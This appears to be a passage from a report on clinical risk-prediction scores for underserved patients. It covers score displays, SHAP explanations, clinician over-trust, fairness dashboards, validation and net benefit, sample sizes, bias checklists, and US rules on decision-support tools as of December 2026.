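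Colour is quick to read. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 19 of 23 clinicians found a coloured bar easy to interpret, and 11 said a score on a coloured scale, with no explanation, was enough to convince them to accept or reject a recommendation. But colour can conflict with other information, such as the order of a list. A clinician quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, expected the red entries to be at the top of a list, but the software had sorted it by number.

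Tiers can also separate patients who have almost the same risk, for example when a clinic divides its patients into four risk groups, as a large Welsh trial did. Showing the number beside the tier helps. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, mental health staff who tried the tool generally used the category and the percentage together, and several said the percentage showed how far apart two people were in risk.

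Trend lines and maps need particular care with underserved patients. In the New York points table, a first recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia adds 7.7 points. On a trend line, this would look like a sudden decline in health even if the patient had been ill for years. Patients without an address on file would not appear on a map. UC Davis could not assign a neighbourhood index to 10,419 patients, mainly because it had no address for them.

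### How doctors respond to risk numbers

Doctors estimate risk better when they see an absolute number, but they often make the same decision as before. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 cancer doctors to estimate how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live. The doctors then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. The prediction was a range of months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, or both.

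Before seeing a prediction, doctors were accurate 55% of the time, with accuracy defined as being within a third of a published index's estimate. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points with the range of months, by 33 with both formats, and by 2 with the comparison alone, which was not statistically significant. The test favoured the range because the researchers had centred it on the answer they counted as correct. A comparison might work better for deciding whom to call first. The predictions hardly changed how often doctors recommended palliative care or a conversation about the patient's wishes.

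Experiments in primary care have had similar results. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) showed 157 British general practitioners (GPs) 20 descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. In 26% of cases, the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer the patient after seeing an algorithm's risk estimate, but they reversed their decision in only 3%.

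*Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, helps to explain why. In it, 200 GPs each judged nine such patients before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate of the risk, shown as both a percentage and a frequency. They judged a referral likely or highly likely in 1,168 of 1,800 cases before seeing the estimate and in 1,156 afterwards. The strongest predictor of referral was how much a GP thought referrals benefited patients, and seeing the estimate did not significantly weaken that influence. GPs who agree that a patient's risk is 5% can therefore still disagree about whether that is high enough to act on.

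This suggests that a better score will not make a community clinic's staff act consistently unless the clinic also agrees on what they should do at each level of risk. The evidence is indirect because these doctors judged one hypothetical patient at a time, whereas a care manager chooses among many real patients.

Clinicians also ask to see how uncertain a prediction is. *Development and Usability of ADappt* describes a focus group for a dementia tool that preferred percentages to a risk table or bar chart and wanted confidence intervals. This is a reasonable request, but an interval can be falsely reassuring when a patient's record contains little information. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of nearly empty records, and 3% of those patients went into hospital. It can estimate that average precisely, with a range of 2.5% to 3.5%. A seriously ill man whom no doctor has seen would get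 the same narrow range as a healthy man with no reason to visit.

### SHAP values: a small example

Many displays include a chart of feature contributions, with one bar for each item that raised or lowered the score. The usual method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose a model uses only two features and makes these predictions:

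| In the patient's record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4% |
| Three emergency visits only | 10% |
| Two missed appointments only | 6% |
| Both | 20% |

A patient with both features has a risk of 20%, which is 16 points above the starting level of 4%. If the emergency visits go into the calculation first, they add 6 points (from 4% to 10%). If they go in after the missed appointments, they add 14 (from 6% to 20%). SHAP takes the average, 10 points. The missed appointments add 2 points if they go in first and 10 if they go in second, an average of 6. The starting level and the two contributions add up to the patient's risk: 4 + 10 + 6 = 20.

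With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could enter:

contribution of feature i = sum over every set S of [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here S is a set of the other features, s is the number of features in it, M is the total number of features, and f is the predicted risk when the model uses the patient's values for that set and reference values for the rest. The UC Davis model has 31 features, so there are more than a billion such sets for each feature, and software generally uses shortcuts rather than evaluating every set.

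A simpler method removes one feature at a time and records how far the risk falls. In the example, removing the emergency visits lowers the risk by 14 points and removing the missed appointments lowers it by 10. These add up to 24, more than the 16 points to be explained. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented 65-year-old smoker whose predicted cancer risk is 31.9%, yet the contributions of her six main features add up to about 108 points. Each number is correct for removing that feature alone, but a reader who took them as shares of her risk would be confused.

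Rago and colleagues tested SHAP charts and the simpler method on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants had to choose the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four options. With SHAP, both groups did about as well as if they had guessed, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and 6.2 out of 10. Ratings were higher for the simpler method written as sentences, at 6.6 and 6.7, but this may reflect a preference for text, because the researchers did not test SHAP in that form.

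### Explanations mistaken for causes

In the example, missed appointments contribute 6 percentage points to a risk of 20%. The model provides no evidence that giving the patient a lift to every appointment would reduce the risk to 14%. Patients who miss appointments may go into hospital more often because they are ill, homeless or caring for someone else, and a lift would not change any of those things.

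*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that published studies have mistakenly treated a factor's contribution to a score as a cause of the outcome, and that standard contribution methods cannot support causal claims without strong extra assumptions. Ordinary users make this mistake too. In the *EUCA* (2021) user study, one participant looking at a health prediction said the chart showed what mattered most, "so you could target the biggest factors". The biggest factors in a care management list are often past emergency visits, which nobody can change.

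*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives an example from job services. A chart may correctly show that being over 55 raised a person's predicted risk of long-term unemployment, but a caseworker may conclude from it that age itself keeps people out of work. The paper also warns that a feature's contribution can change when the model includes closely related features. If the invented model also counted days spent in the emergency room, the contribution of emergency care might be split between two shorter bars, and missed appointments might move to the top of the chart even though nothing about the patient had changed.

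### Excessive trust in the score

Explanations do not reliably help clinicians notice a wrong prediction. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed 10 Italian hospital clinicians real COVID-19 cases with predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. Every clinician saw five correct predictions and five wrong ones, each with SHAP and two other kinds of explanation. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but on average they agreed with 86% of all the predictions they saw. Because only half of the predictions were correct, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones on average.

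The study was very small, and the cases the model got wrong seem to have been harder to judge. It also did not test clinicians without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high agreement. But SHAP, the explanation method the clinicians liked best, did not prevent it.

The British GPs were much less ready to follow an algorithm. One difference is that they recorded their own judgement before seeing the score, whereas the Italian clinicians saw the prediction first. A clinic could copy the British procedure by asking nurses to review a few records each week before they see the scores. Nobody tested this in these studies, but it would take little time and might reveal patients whose risk the score underestimates.

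A persuasive explanation can make excessive trust worse by leading clinicians to accept wrong advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how 63 surgeons and physicians responded to advice about ordering blood before surgery. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP.

### What a display for underserved patients should add

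Health care providers interviewed for *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* wanted risk shown as a percentage, with the baseline risk prominent and details available on request. Those are good defaults for any clinic. For patients who have had little care, the screen needs to show three more things.

The score display should include a warning when a patient's record contains little data. A line such as "no visits in the past year; risk unknown" would distinguish these patients from those whose records give good reason to expect low risk. The warning should also appear when the clinic receives no data from local hospitals.

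Staff also need to know how recent the data are, because they may be much older than the score. The Veterans Health Administration recalculates its scores every week, but a weekly score built on insurance claims that arrive three months late would still leave out a hospital admission from last month. The display should give the date of the most recent data from each source.

Finally, staff need a reason they can act on, kept separate from the chart of contributions. An entry for an invented patient might read:

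- **Risk:** about 20 in 100 patients with this score go into hospital within a year. The clinic average is 6 in 100.
- **Data:** clinic records to 30 September, hospital records to 30 June.
- **Gaps:** one visit in the past year. Housing not asked about.
- **Possible action:** blood pressure medicine not collected since July. Prefers calls in Spanish, after 5 pm.

Some clinicians want software to suggest what would lower a score. Eight of those interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* favoured combining types of explanation, such as SHAP and "what-if" scenarios, which show how a prediction would change if the inputs changed. Like contribution charts, these scenarios can lead staff to mistake the inputs for causes. It is safer to show staff that a prescription is uncollected, because a nurse has good reason to ask about it whether or not it affects the score.

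The Veterans Health Administration uses a display built around such reasons. *Embracing Co-Design and Interprofessional Teamwork to Build an Innovative Dashboard* describes how it lists the social needs veterans have reported, alongside clinical details, so that staff can follow up. In a 2024 survey, 30 of the 46 medical centres that rated the dashboard called it very useful, and one called it useless. These ratings are staff opinions and do not show that more veterans got help. The dashboard does avoid one problem with risk scores, because each entry is already something a social worker can offer to help with.

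### Dashboards for managers

Managers need to know which groups the score works poorly for, and they can't see this on an individual patient's screen. A fairness dashboard reports measures such as missed cases for each group. The table below, calculated from the published sensitivities at the threshold of 60, shows what a dashboard might contain for emergency visits at UC Davis.

| Group | Patients with an emergency visit | Missed by the score | 95% confidence interval |
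|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,367 | 50% | 48% to 53% |
| Black | 322 | 40% | 35% to 46% |
| Hispanic | 393 | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 243 | 59% | 52% to 65% |
| Multiracial | 96 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8 | 25% | 3% to 65% |

The score missed two of eight American Indian and Alaska Native patients, a result compatible with almost any level of performance. Without the counts and intervals, this group would appear to be the best served, and a dashboard that coloured the lowest figure green would reinforce that false impression. The Hispanic result deserves attention because its interval lies entirely above the one for White patients.

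For very small groups, a manager could combine several years of data. Four times as many patients would roughly halve the width of an interval, provided the model and the clinic had not changed much over those years. Staff could also review each missed case by hand, which takes little time if there are only two.

The dashboard should also count patients whose race or ethnicity isn't recorded. UC Davis had 14,175 such patients, nearly 10% of the total, and a chart divided by race would leave them out unless it had a row for "unknown".

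Before showing managers a calibration plot, an analyst should correct the overall error and then plot each group with intervals. On the original UC Davis scale, every group's curve would lie far below the diagonal, and the much smaller gaps between groups would be hard to see. The intervals show how uncertain each group's rate is. Among flagged American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for example, 27% were hospitalized, with an interval of 15% to 43%, while the interval for White patients was 19% to 21%.

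### What patients are told

UC Davis tells patients that a model identified them for outreach. The team asked patients how best to talk about algorithms in care, then created a "smart phrase", ready-made text in the record system, for the explanation. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* does not give the wording. Care managers review each patient's record and talk to the patient before enrolling them, so they can present the call as an offer of help and answer questions about it.

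A score shown without explanation could do more harm than good. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, a patient imagined getting a score of 100 and thinking "oh i passed", then wondering why a doctor had come to talk and child protection staff to take their child. A high score usually means success in other settings, and a parent who has had dealings with the authorities may see a risk flag as a threat.

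Patients also misread risk when software gives them more context. *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals* tested three ways of showing results online. Patients correctly judged whether the risk was low, medium or high only 45% to 55% of the time. They often mistook medium risk for low, and with every layout at least two patients mistook high risk for low. A clinic that stores risk scores where patients can open them should expect similar mistakes, and more of them if the text is only in English.

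GPs interviewed for *Communicating cardiovascular disease risk* considered absolute risk unsuitable for less educated patients, and some used coloured charts or words instead. Simpler formats can help anyone, but if staff decide who gets an explanation by guessing at patients' education, underserved patients will probably hear less about their own care than others do.

Labels can also carry stigma. Young people interviewed for *'It is just a prediction; it's, like, not fact'* worried about how an "at risk" label would affect someone who had never thought of themselves as unwell. Clinicians who used the violence risk tool, who were not themselves being labelled, generally did not see labelling as a concern. In a clinic record, the label "high utiliser" could make the next nurse less sympathetic, while "offer a care plan" would prompt the same action without describing the patient as a burden.

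Most patients interviewed for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* nevertheless favoured using machine learning on patient records to find people at risk of suicide. Many of those who were reluctant described bad experiences of mental health care, particularly treatment against their will. For such patients, it matters that the caller says early on that the help is voluntary and that refusing it will not affect their other care.

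The UC Davis framework goes further and recommends telling patients and communities how well a model works for their group. UC Davis Health's public account reports that the model underpredicted risk for African American and Hispanic patients. It then says that the team found the ideal threshold to reduce this underprediction. This could mislead readers, because a new threshold would not change any prediction and, according to the published study, the team kept the old threshold of 60.

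## Checking a score before it is used

A clinic can tell patients how well a score works for people like them only if someone has tested it. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with the outcomes of patients whose data were not used to build it. Developers and clinics can validate a model in stages, each closer to everyday use.

| Check | What happens | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
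| Review of target and inputs | Staff read a description of the model before anyone runs it | A target that understates some patients' needs, or inputs that mostly reflect access to care |
| Internal test | Developers test the model on patients held back from the same data | Chance patterns that the model learned |
| Later-year test | Developers test it at the same sites in a later year | Dependence on old coding habits, treatments or patients |
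| Test at another site | Researchers test it in a different health system | Dependence on one system's patients or records |
| Test on the clinic's own patients | The clinic scores past patients and looks up what happened to them | Poor ranking, wrong risks or missed groups at this clinic |
| Silent run | The live software scores current patients and nobody acts on the result | Late or missing data, or more flags than staff can handle |
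| Monitoring | Staff repeat the checks after launch | Decline over time, or unequal follow-up of flagged patients |

### From the design review to the clinic's own patients

The design review needs only a description of the model and a meeting. It is the best chance to catch label bias, because later tests compare the score with the recorded target and cannot detect bias in the target itself.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are signs that a person sees doctors often, so the model could underestimate the risk for someone who rarely sees one. A reviewer can catch such inputs by asking, for each feature, whether a patient with the same illness but no doctor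 would have it.

The New York team held back a fifth of its patients for the internal test. Developers with less data often use cross-validation instead. They divide the patients into, for example, five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has been used for testing. All of one patient's records must stay in the same group. If a patient's 2023 record is used for training and their 2024 record for testing, the model may do well partly because it has already learned that patient's history.

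A test on data from a later year is harder to pass. For example, developers might train a model on 2023 records and 2024 outcomes, then test it on 2024 records and 2025 outcomes. HATRIX, a hospital readmission model, was validated repeatedly over two and a half years, which Wang and colleagues consider rare.

A score can lose more accuracy when it moves to another site than it does over time. Wang and colleagues cite a model for predicting sudden kidney injury that performed excellently at the hospital where researchers built it and less well at five others, whose patients had different risk factors. The Florida polysocial score did worse than guessing when researchers first applied it to general primary care patients in the same health system. Good results elsewhere are encouraging, but a clinic still needs to test the score on its own patients.

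To test a score on its own patients, a clinic picks a past date, such as 1 January 2025, and calculates everyone's score using only what the record contained that day. It then identifies which patients went into hospital over the following year. Staff should check the date on which each entry reached the record, because a diagnosis that a hospital made in December 2024 may not have reached the clinic until March. If the test includes that diagnosis, the score will look better than it could have been in use.

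It also helps to compare the score with a simple rule, such as calling every patient who was in hospital last year. If the score does no better than the rule, the clinic doesn't need to pay for it.

### Silent runs and monitoring

In a silent run, sometimes called shadow mode, the software scores current patients every day or week, but staff don't see the results or don't act on them. The main purpose is to test the data supply. Suppose a patient leaves hospital on 3 March and the hospital's record arrives in May. A test on old data would include that admission in the April score, but the live score in April could not. Recalculating the April scores in June, when the late records are in, shows how many patients would have been in the wrong place on the list.

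A silent run is usually too short to measure accuracy. The invented clinic with 1,000 patients expects 60 admissions a year, so a three-month run would include about 15, and the score might have flagged four of them. A clinic could extend the run to a full year, but in the first few months it would learn much of what it needs to know about late data, missing fields and the length of the list. Nurses can also write down whom they would have called without the score, which gives the clinic a baseline for later.

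Once staff start acting on the score, its accuracy becomes harder to interpret. Suppose 15 of the 50 flagged patients would have been admitted to hospital, and the nurse's calls prevent five of those admissions. The positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20% because the programme is working. An analyst who did not realise this might recalibrate the score downwards, and next year's list would leave out the kind of patient the calls had helped. Patients just below the threshold give a cleaner comparison, since their scores did not prompt a call.

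Monitoring also has to cover what staff do with a flag, which no earlier check can show. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read invented criminal cases, some with a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor defendants. Nurses offering help are in a very different position from judges, but a clinic can easily check whether its staff respond to flags differently across groups by counting how many flagged patients in each group they called, reached and enrolled.

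A log of both the model's recommendations and the clinicians' decisions is also useful, because without both, nobody can tell how often clinicians overrule the model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

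The clinic should decide before launch what would make it stop using the score. The risk that a given score indicates can change gradually. Within four years, the top percentiles of the veterans' score indicated a lower risk than they had at first.

### Net benefit

A good AUROC does not tell a clinic whether using the score is better than calling everybody, calling nobody or following a simple rule. Net benefit does. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006, and for a whole clinic it is:

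net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP is the number of flagged patients who do not, and N is the total number of patients. The threshold risk, t, is the lowest risk at which the clinic thinks a call is worth making. If t is 20%, the clinic accepts four unneeded calls to reach one patient who would be admitted, so each unneeded call offsets a quarter of the benefit of a useful one. If t is 10%, each offsets a ninth.

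The table compares five options for the invented clinic. The figures for the simple rule are new, and the others follow from the earlier example.

| Whom the nurse calls | Calls | Future admissions reached | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, t = 20% | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 60 | −175 | −44.4 |
| Anyone in hospital last year | 70 | 16 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
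| Top 50 by score | 50 | 15 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Top 100 by score | 100 | 24 | 5.0 | 15.6 |

For the top 50 patients at a threshold of 20%, the calculation is 15 − 35 × 0.25 = 6.25. Calling these 50 patients is worth as much to the clinic as reaching about six patients who would be admitted, with no unneeded calls.

Whether a second nurse is worthwhile depends on t, the lowest risk that the clinic thinks justifies a call. The next 50 patients on the list have an average risk of 18%, so calling them adds to the net benefit if t is 10% and reduces it if t is 20%. A clinic should therefore choose t before it sees the results, so that neither it nor a vendor can pick the value that makes the score look best.

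Net benefit also reflects calibration, which AUROC does not measure. In the earlier example, a fault halved every prediction, so a clinic with a 20% cut-off called only patients whose true risk was above 40%. If there are ten such patients and five go into hospital, the net benefit falls from 6.25 to 5 − 5 × 0.25 = 3.75.

Net benefit is less useful when the number of calls is fixed. If every option uses 50 calls, the one that reaches the most patients who are later admitted always has the highest net benefit, so the clinic can just count those patients. Net benefit also counts each flagged patient who is later admitted as a full benefit, even if the call did nothing to prevent the admission. Only a trial of the whole programme can show whether the calls help.

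### How many outcomes a group needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the outcome, so a large group with few admissions still gives a poor estimate. The approximate number of outcomes needed is:

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / h²

Here s is the sensitivity and h is the margin of error on either side of it for a 95% confidence interval. The number is largest when s is 50%, so 50% is a cautious value for planning. The table uses that value with two outcome rates, 6% from the invented clinic and 2.9% from the New York data.

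| Margin of error | Patients with the outcome | Group size at a 6% rate | Group size at a 2.9% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | 6,400 | 13,200 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| ±15 points | 43 | 720 | 1,500 |
| ±20 points | 24 | 400 | 830 |

About 100 outcomes per group is a reasonable minimum for a usable estimate and a common rule of thumb for validating a model at a new site. One participant in the community health center project suggested 1,000 patients per site, which by this standard is enough only for a rough overall check. At a 6% outcome rate, 1,000 patients would include 60 outcomes, for a margin of about 13 points. A group making up a fifth of those patients would have 12 outcomes and a margin of about 28 points.

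Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. To measure a gap in sensitivity to within 5 points, a clinic needs about 768 outcomes in each group, or 12,800 patients in each if 6% have the outcome. An average American health center has about 24,000 patients, so it could not confirm in one year that it met the New York team's 5-point limit for missed cases.

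Calibration gaps can be just as hard to find. The log-odds gap for Black patients at UC Davis was 0.129. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, with a much larger comparison group, a health system needs roughly:

(2.8 / 0.129)² ≈ 470 outcomes in the smaller group

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. At a 6% rate, the smaller group would need nearly 8,000 patients. Most clinics will therefore never detect a gap like this on their own, and a non-significant result from one clinic is very weak evidence that no gap exists.

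### What a clinic with few patients can do

The most effective remedy for small samples is to pool data from several clinics. Suppose a clinic's Vietnamese-speaking patients had 20 admissions last year and the score flagged five of them, a sensitivity of 25%. The score's sensitivity for everyone else is 40%, but the 95% interval for the Vietnamese-speaking patients runs from 11% to 47%, so the score might work equally well for both groups. If five similar clinics each had the same result, the score would have flagged 25 of 100 admissions, with an interval of 18% to 34%. That whole interval is below 40%, which is good evidence that the score works less well for these patients.

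*Risk Stratification Running Meeting Notes* describes one way to pool data from several clinics. The NACHC team planned to sign one agreement with a network of clinics, which would handle agreements with its members. Each clinic could opt in or out, and the data could carry made-up clinic names. Pooling can hide a clinic whose results differ from the rest, for instance because it gets no data from its local hospital, so each clinic should still check its own figures.

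A clinic that cannot pool its data can accept wide confidence intervals and look only for large failures. If the score flagged one of 24 admissions in a group, the interval for the share flagged would run from about 1% to 20%, enough to show that the score is of little use for that group.

Reading charts, the third option, can explain failures that statistics only detect. Reading the records of all 15 Vietnamese-speaking patients whose admissions the score missed would take five hours, at 20 minutes each. Some records may lack earlier hospital visits, in which case the clinic needs better data. Others may describe symptoms that nobody followed up, perhaps because no interpreter was available. Some admissions, such as for a broken leg, may have been impossible to predict. Staff should also read some records of low-scoring patients who stayed out of hospital, because a few of them may be seriously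 ill and getting no care, and a test against admissions would count their low scores as correct.

Chart review can check the data as well as the predictions. Before analysing its model, the UC Davis team reviewed the charts of randomly chosen patients to confirm that its measures were complete and valid.

### Guidance and checklists

| Guidance | Mainly for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Researchers who publish a model | To list what a paper must report |
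| PROBAST+AI (2025) | People who judge a published model | To find weaknesses in how researchers built or tested it |
| Bias checklist (2022) | Developers and buyers | To find where bias could enter |
| BE-FAIR (2025) | Health systems | To organise a fairness project from start to finish |
| AHRQ/NIMHD principles (2023) | Developers, clinics, vendors and regulators | To set shared aims and responsibilities |

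TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items for reports of prediction models, whether or not they use machine learning. The items include results for important groups of patients, with confidence intervals. A paper can report everything on the list and still describe a bad model, so readers also need a way to judge quality, such as PROBAST+AI. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A clinic manager without training would struggle with some of the statistical questions, but could ask a vendor for a completed copy.

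The checklist from Wang and colleagues is easier to use. The user writes down what the model predicts, how the clinic will use it and which groups could lose out, then gathers the existing evidence. The user then answers 11 questions about six sources of bias, from the model's target to the way staff respond to the score. One question is whether inputs are more likely to be missing for one group than another.

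Wang and colleagues tried the checklist on four hospital readmission models. They judged LACE and HOSPITAL the most likely to introduce bias and HATRIX the least. The commercial ACG model had the most questions they could not answer. All four models predict hospital use, which is an imperfect guide to need. The ratings are expert judgements, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether models that score well on the checklist are fairer to patients.

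*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* covers more of the work around a model. Its nine steps are, in simplified form:

1. Set equity goals at the start, and look for assumptions about race in the plan.
2. Bring in people who know the affected communities as well as technical experts.
3. Review how the health system has treated local underserved groups.
4. Break the training data down by race, income and other characteristics, and share data with other institutions if groups are too small.
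5. Choose inputs with a plausible causal link to the outcome, and decide how to handle missing values.
6. Compare the model's performance between groups.
7. Design outreach that suits patients' languages and cultures, and tell them about the model.
8. Keep monitoring for bias after launch.
9. Work on the wider causes of unequal health.

At UC Davis, the steps on community involvement uncovered a practical problem that no calibration test would have found. Some patients said that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone, so the team changed its procedures to call at different times.

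The project also shows a limit of the framework. The health system had set the target in advance because it wanted fewer unplanned admissions and emergency visits. The team could analyse these two outcomes separately, but it did not choose the target. The project also took two years of regular meetings among specialists in population health, equity and information technology, which few community clinics could manage.

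The AHRQ/NIMHD principles came from a panel that two federal bodies convened, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities. Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, set out five:

- Promote equity at every phase of an algorithm's life.
- Make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable.
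- Involve patients and communities throughout, and earn their trust.
- Identify fairness problems and trade-offs explicitly.
- Hold organisations accountable for fair outcomes.

The panel considers an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This is a stricter standard than calibration, so a perfectly calibrated cost score could still fail it. Chin and colleagues also treat withdrawing an algorithm as a normal part of its life cycle, which helps a clinic that has paid for a score and feels obliged to keep it.

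### How often anyone does these checks

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease (23) or COVID-19 (22) and found that none evaluated a fairness metric such as equal opportunity. It was somewhat common, though, for researchers to compare accuracy between groups, for example AUROCs for men and women. These comparisons can miss differences in calibration, because an AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients within each group.

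Many of the researchers lacked the data for a good comparison. Of the 14 heart disease papers that recorded race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half their patients from one group. Rountree and colleagues searched for papers in November 2023, before TRIPOD+AI came out, so their review cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

Wang and colleagues found the same gap in validation studies of the four widely used readmission models. These studies tested the models in different hospitals and countries, but none compared Black with White patients or poorer with richer ones. The study of 10.6 million discharges later made such a comparison for two of the models, LACE and HOSPITAL.

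In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had done so for bias. Local testing was more common among hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. Testing has probably become more common since then, but community clinics resemble the hospitals that tested least. In the 2024 survey of health centers, fewer than a third said they had the resources to evaluate a model.

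Clinics may also start using a score before anyone has validated it. The health center association planned to validate its risk tool, then study outcomes, then build the tool into record systems. In January 2023, while the association was still choosing partners for the validation, Siouxland was already running reports of patients who scored 17 or more so that staff could follow up with them. Clinics told the association that they found the tool useful, but this does not show that it identifies the right patients.

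### The rules in the United States in December 2026

The most important federal rules are those that place duties on clinics and those that require software developers to disclose information. The government is about to remove the disclosure requirements.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including federally funded health centres. Its rules were still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). The rules cover "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include risk scores. A clinic must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

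The rule covers almost any risk score, because almost all of them use age. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in a letter to providers that it does not prescribe which steps they must take. When it issued the rule in 2024, the department said it would consider an organisation's size and resources.

The rule focuses on inputs, so it can miss other sources of bias. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm regards as the cause of much of the bias in health care AI. A clinic could list every input that measures a protected characteristic without checking whether cost was a suitable target for the score to predict. Insurance status and income are not protected characteristics, so the law would not require a check for the gap between insured and uninsured patients that the New York audit found.

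A change in how HHS enforces an older civil rights law may weaken protection further. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In 2026, HHS stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact is the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. One example is a cost score that leaves out race but ranks Black patients too low. It is unclear how much the change affects Section 1557, whose written duties on decision support tools are separate.

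The disclosure requirements apply to companies with federally certified record systems. Since January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool in such a system has had to manage the tool's risks and make 31 facts about it available to users. These include who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The definition of a predictive tool, given in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data". The New York points table would fit that definition, but the AAFP rubric probably would not, because people chose its weights.

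ONC, the federal health IT office, has repealed both requirements. It first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to "fully remove" what it called AI model cards. The final rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirements apply until then, so a clinic with a predictive tool in its record system should save a copy of the model card now.

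Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards were meant for the people who buy and oversee software.

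The critics have the stronger case on community clinics. A clinic that cannot test a model itself depends heavily on what the developer discloses, even if a nurse with 50 calls to make has no reason to read about training data. The FDA does not review many of the decision support tools in record systems. From 28 December, the developer will no longer have a certification duty to explain how the score works, but the clinic will still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination.

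State laws on AI vary, so a clinic needs to check its own state's current law before it starts using a score. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients about any use of AI in their care. Under the same law, unequal effects alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on discrimination by AI in important decisions, then postponed its start.

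### Vendors, clinics and outside help

With the federal requirement ending, the contract becomes the main way to get information from a vendor. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update of the model. A workable division of labour would be:

| Task | Vendor | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Target and inputs | Describes both in writing | Decides whether they suit its patients |
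| Results by group | Supplies counts as well as percentages | Repeats the test on its own patients, alone or through a network |
| Data supply | Lists every source the score needs | Confirms in a silent run that the data arrive on time |
| Updates | Gives notice and new test results | Repeats its checks before switching |
| Use of the score | Allows the clinic to export scores and share them for testing | Sets the threshold, logs what staff do and decides when to stop |

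The right to export scores is easy to overlook. Without it, neither a clinic nor anyone it asks for help can compare old scores with later admissions.

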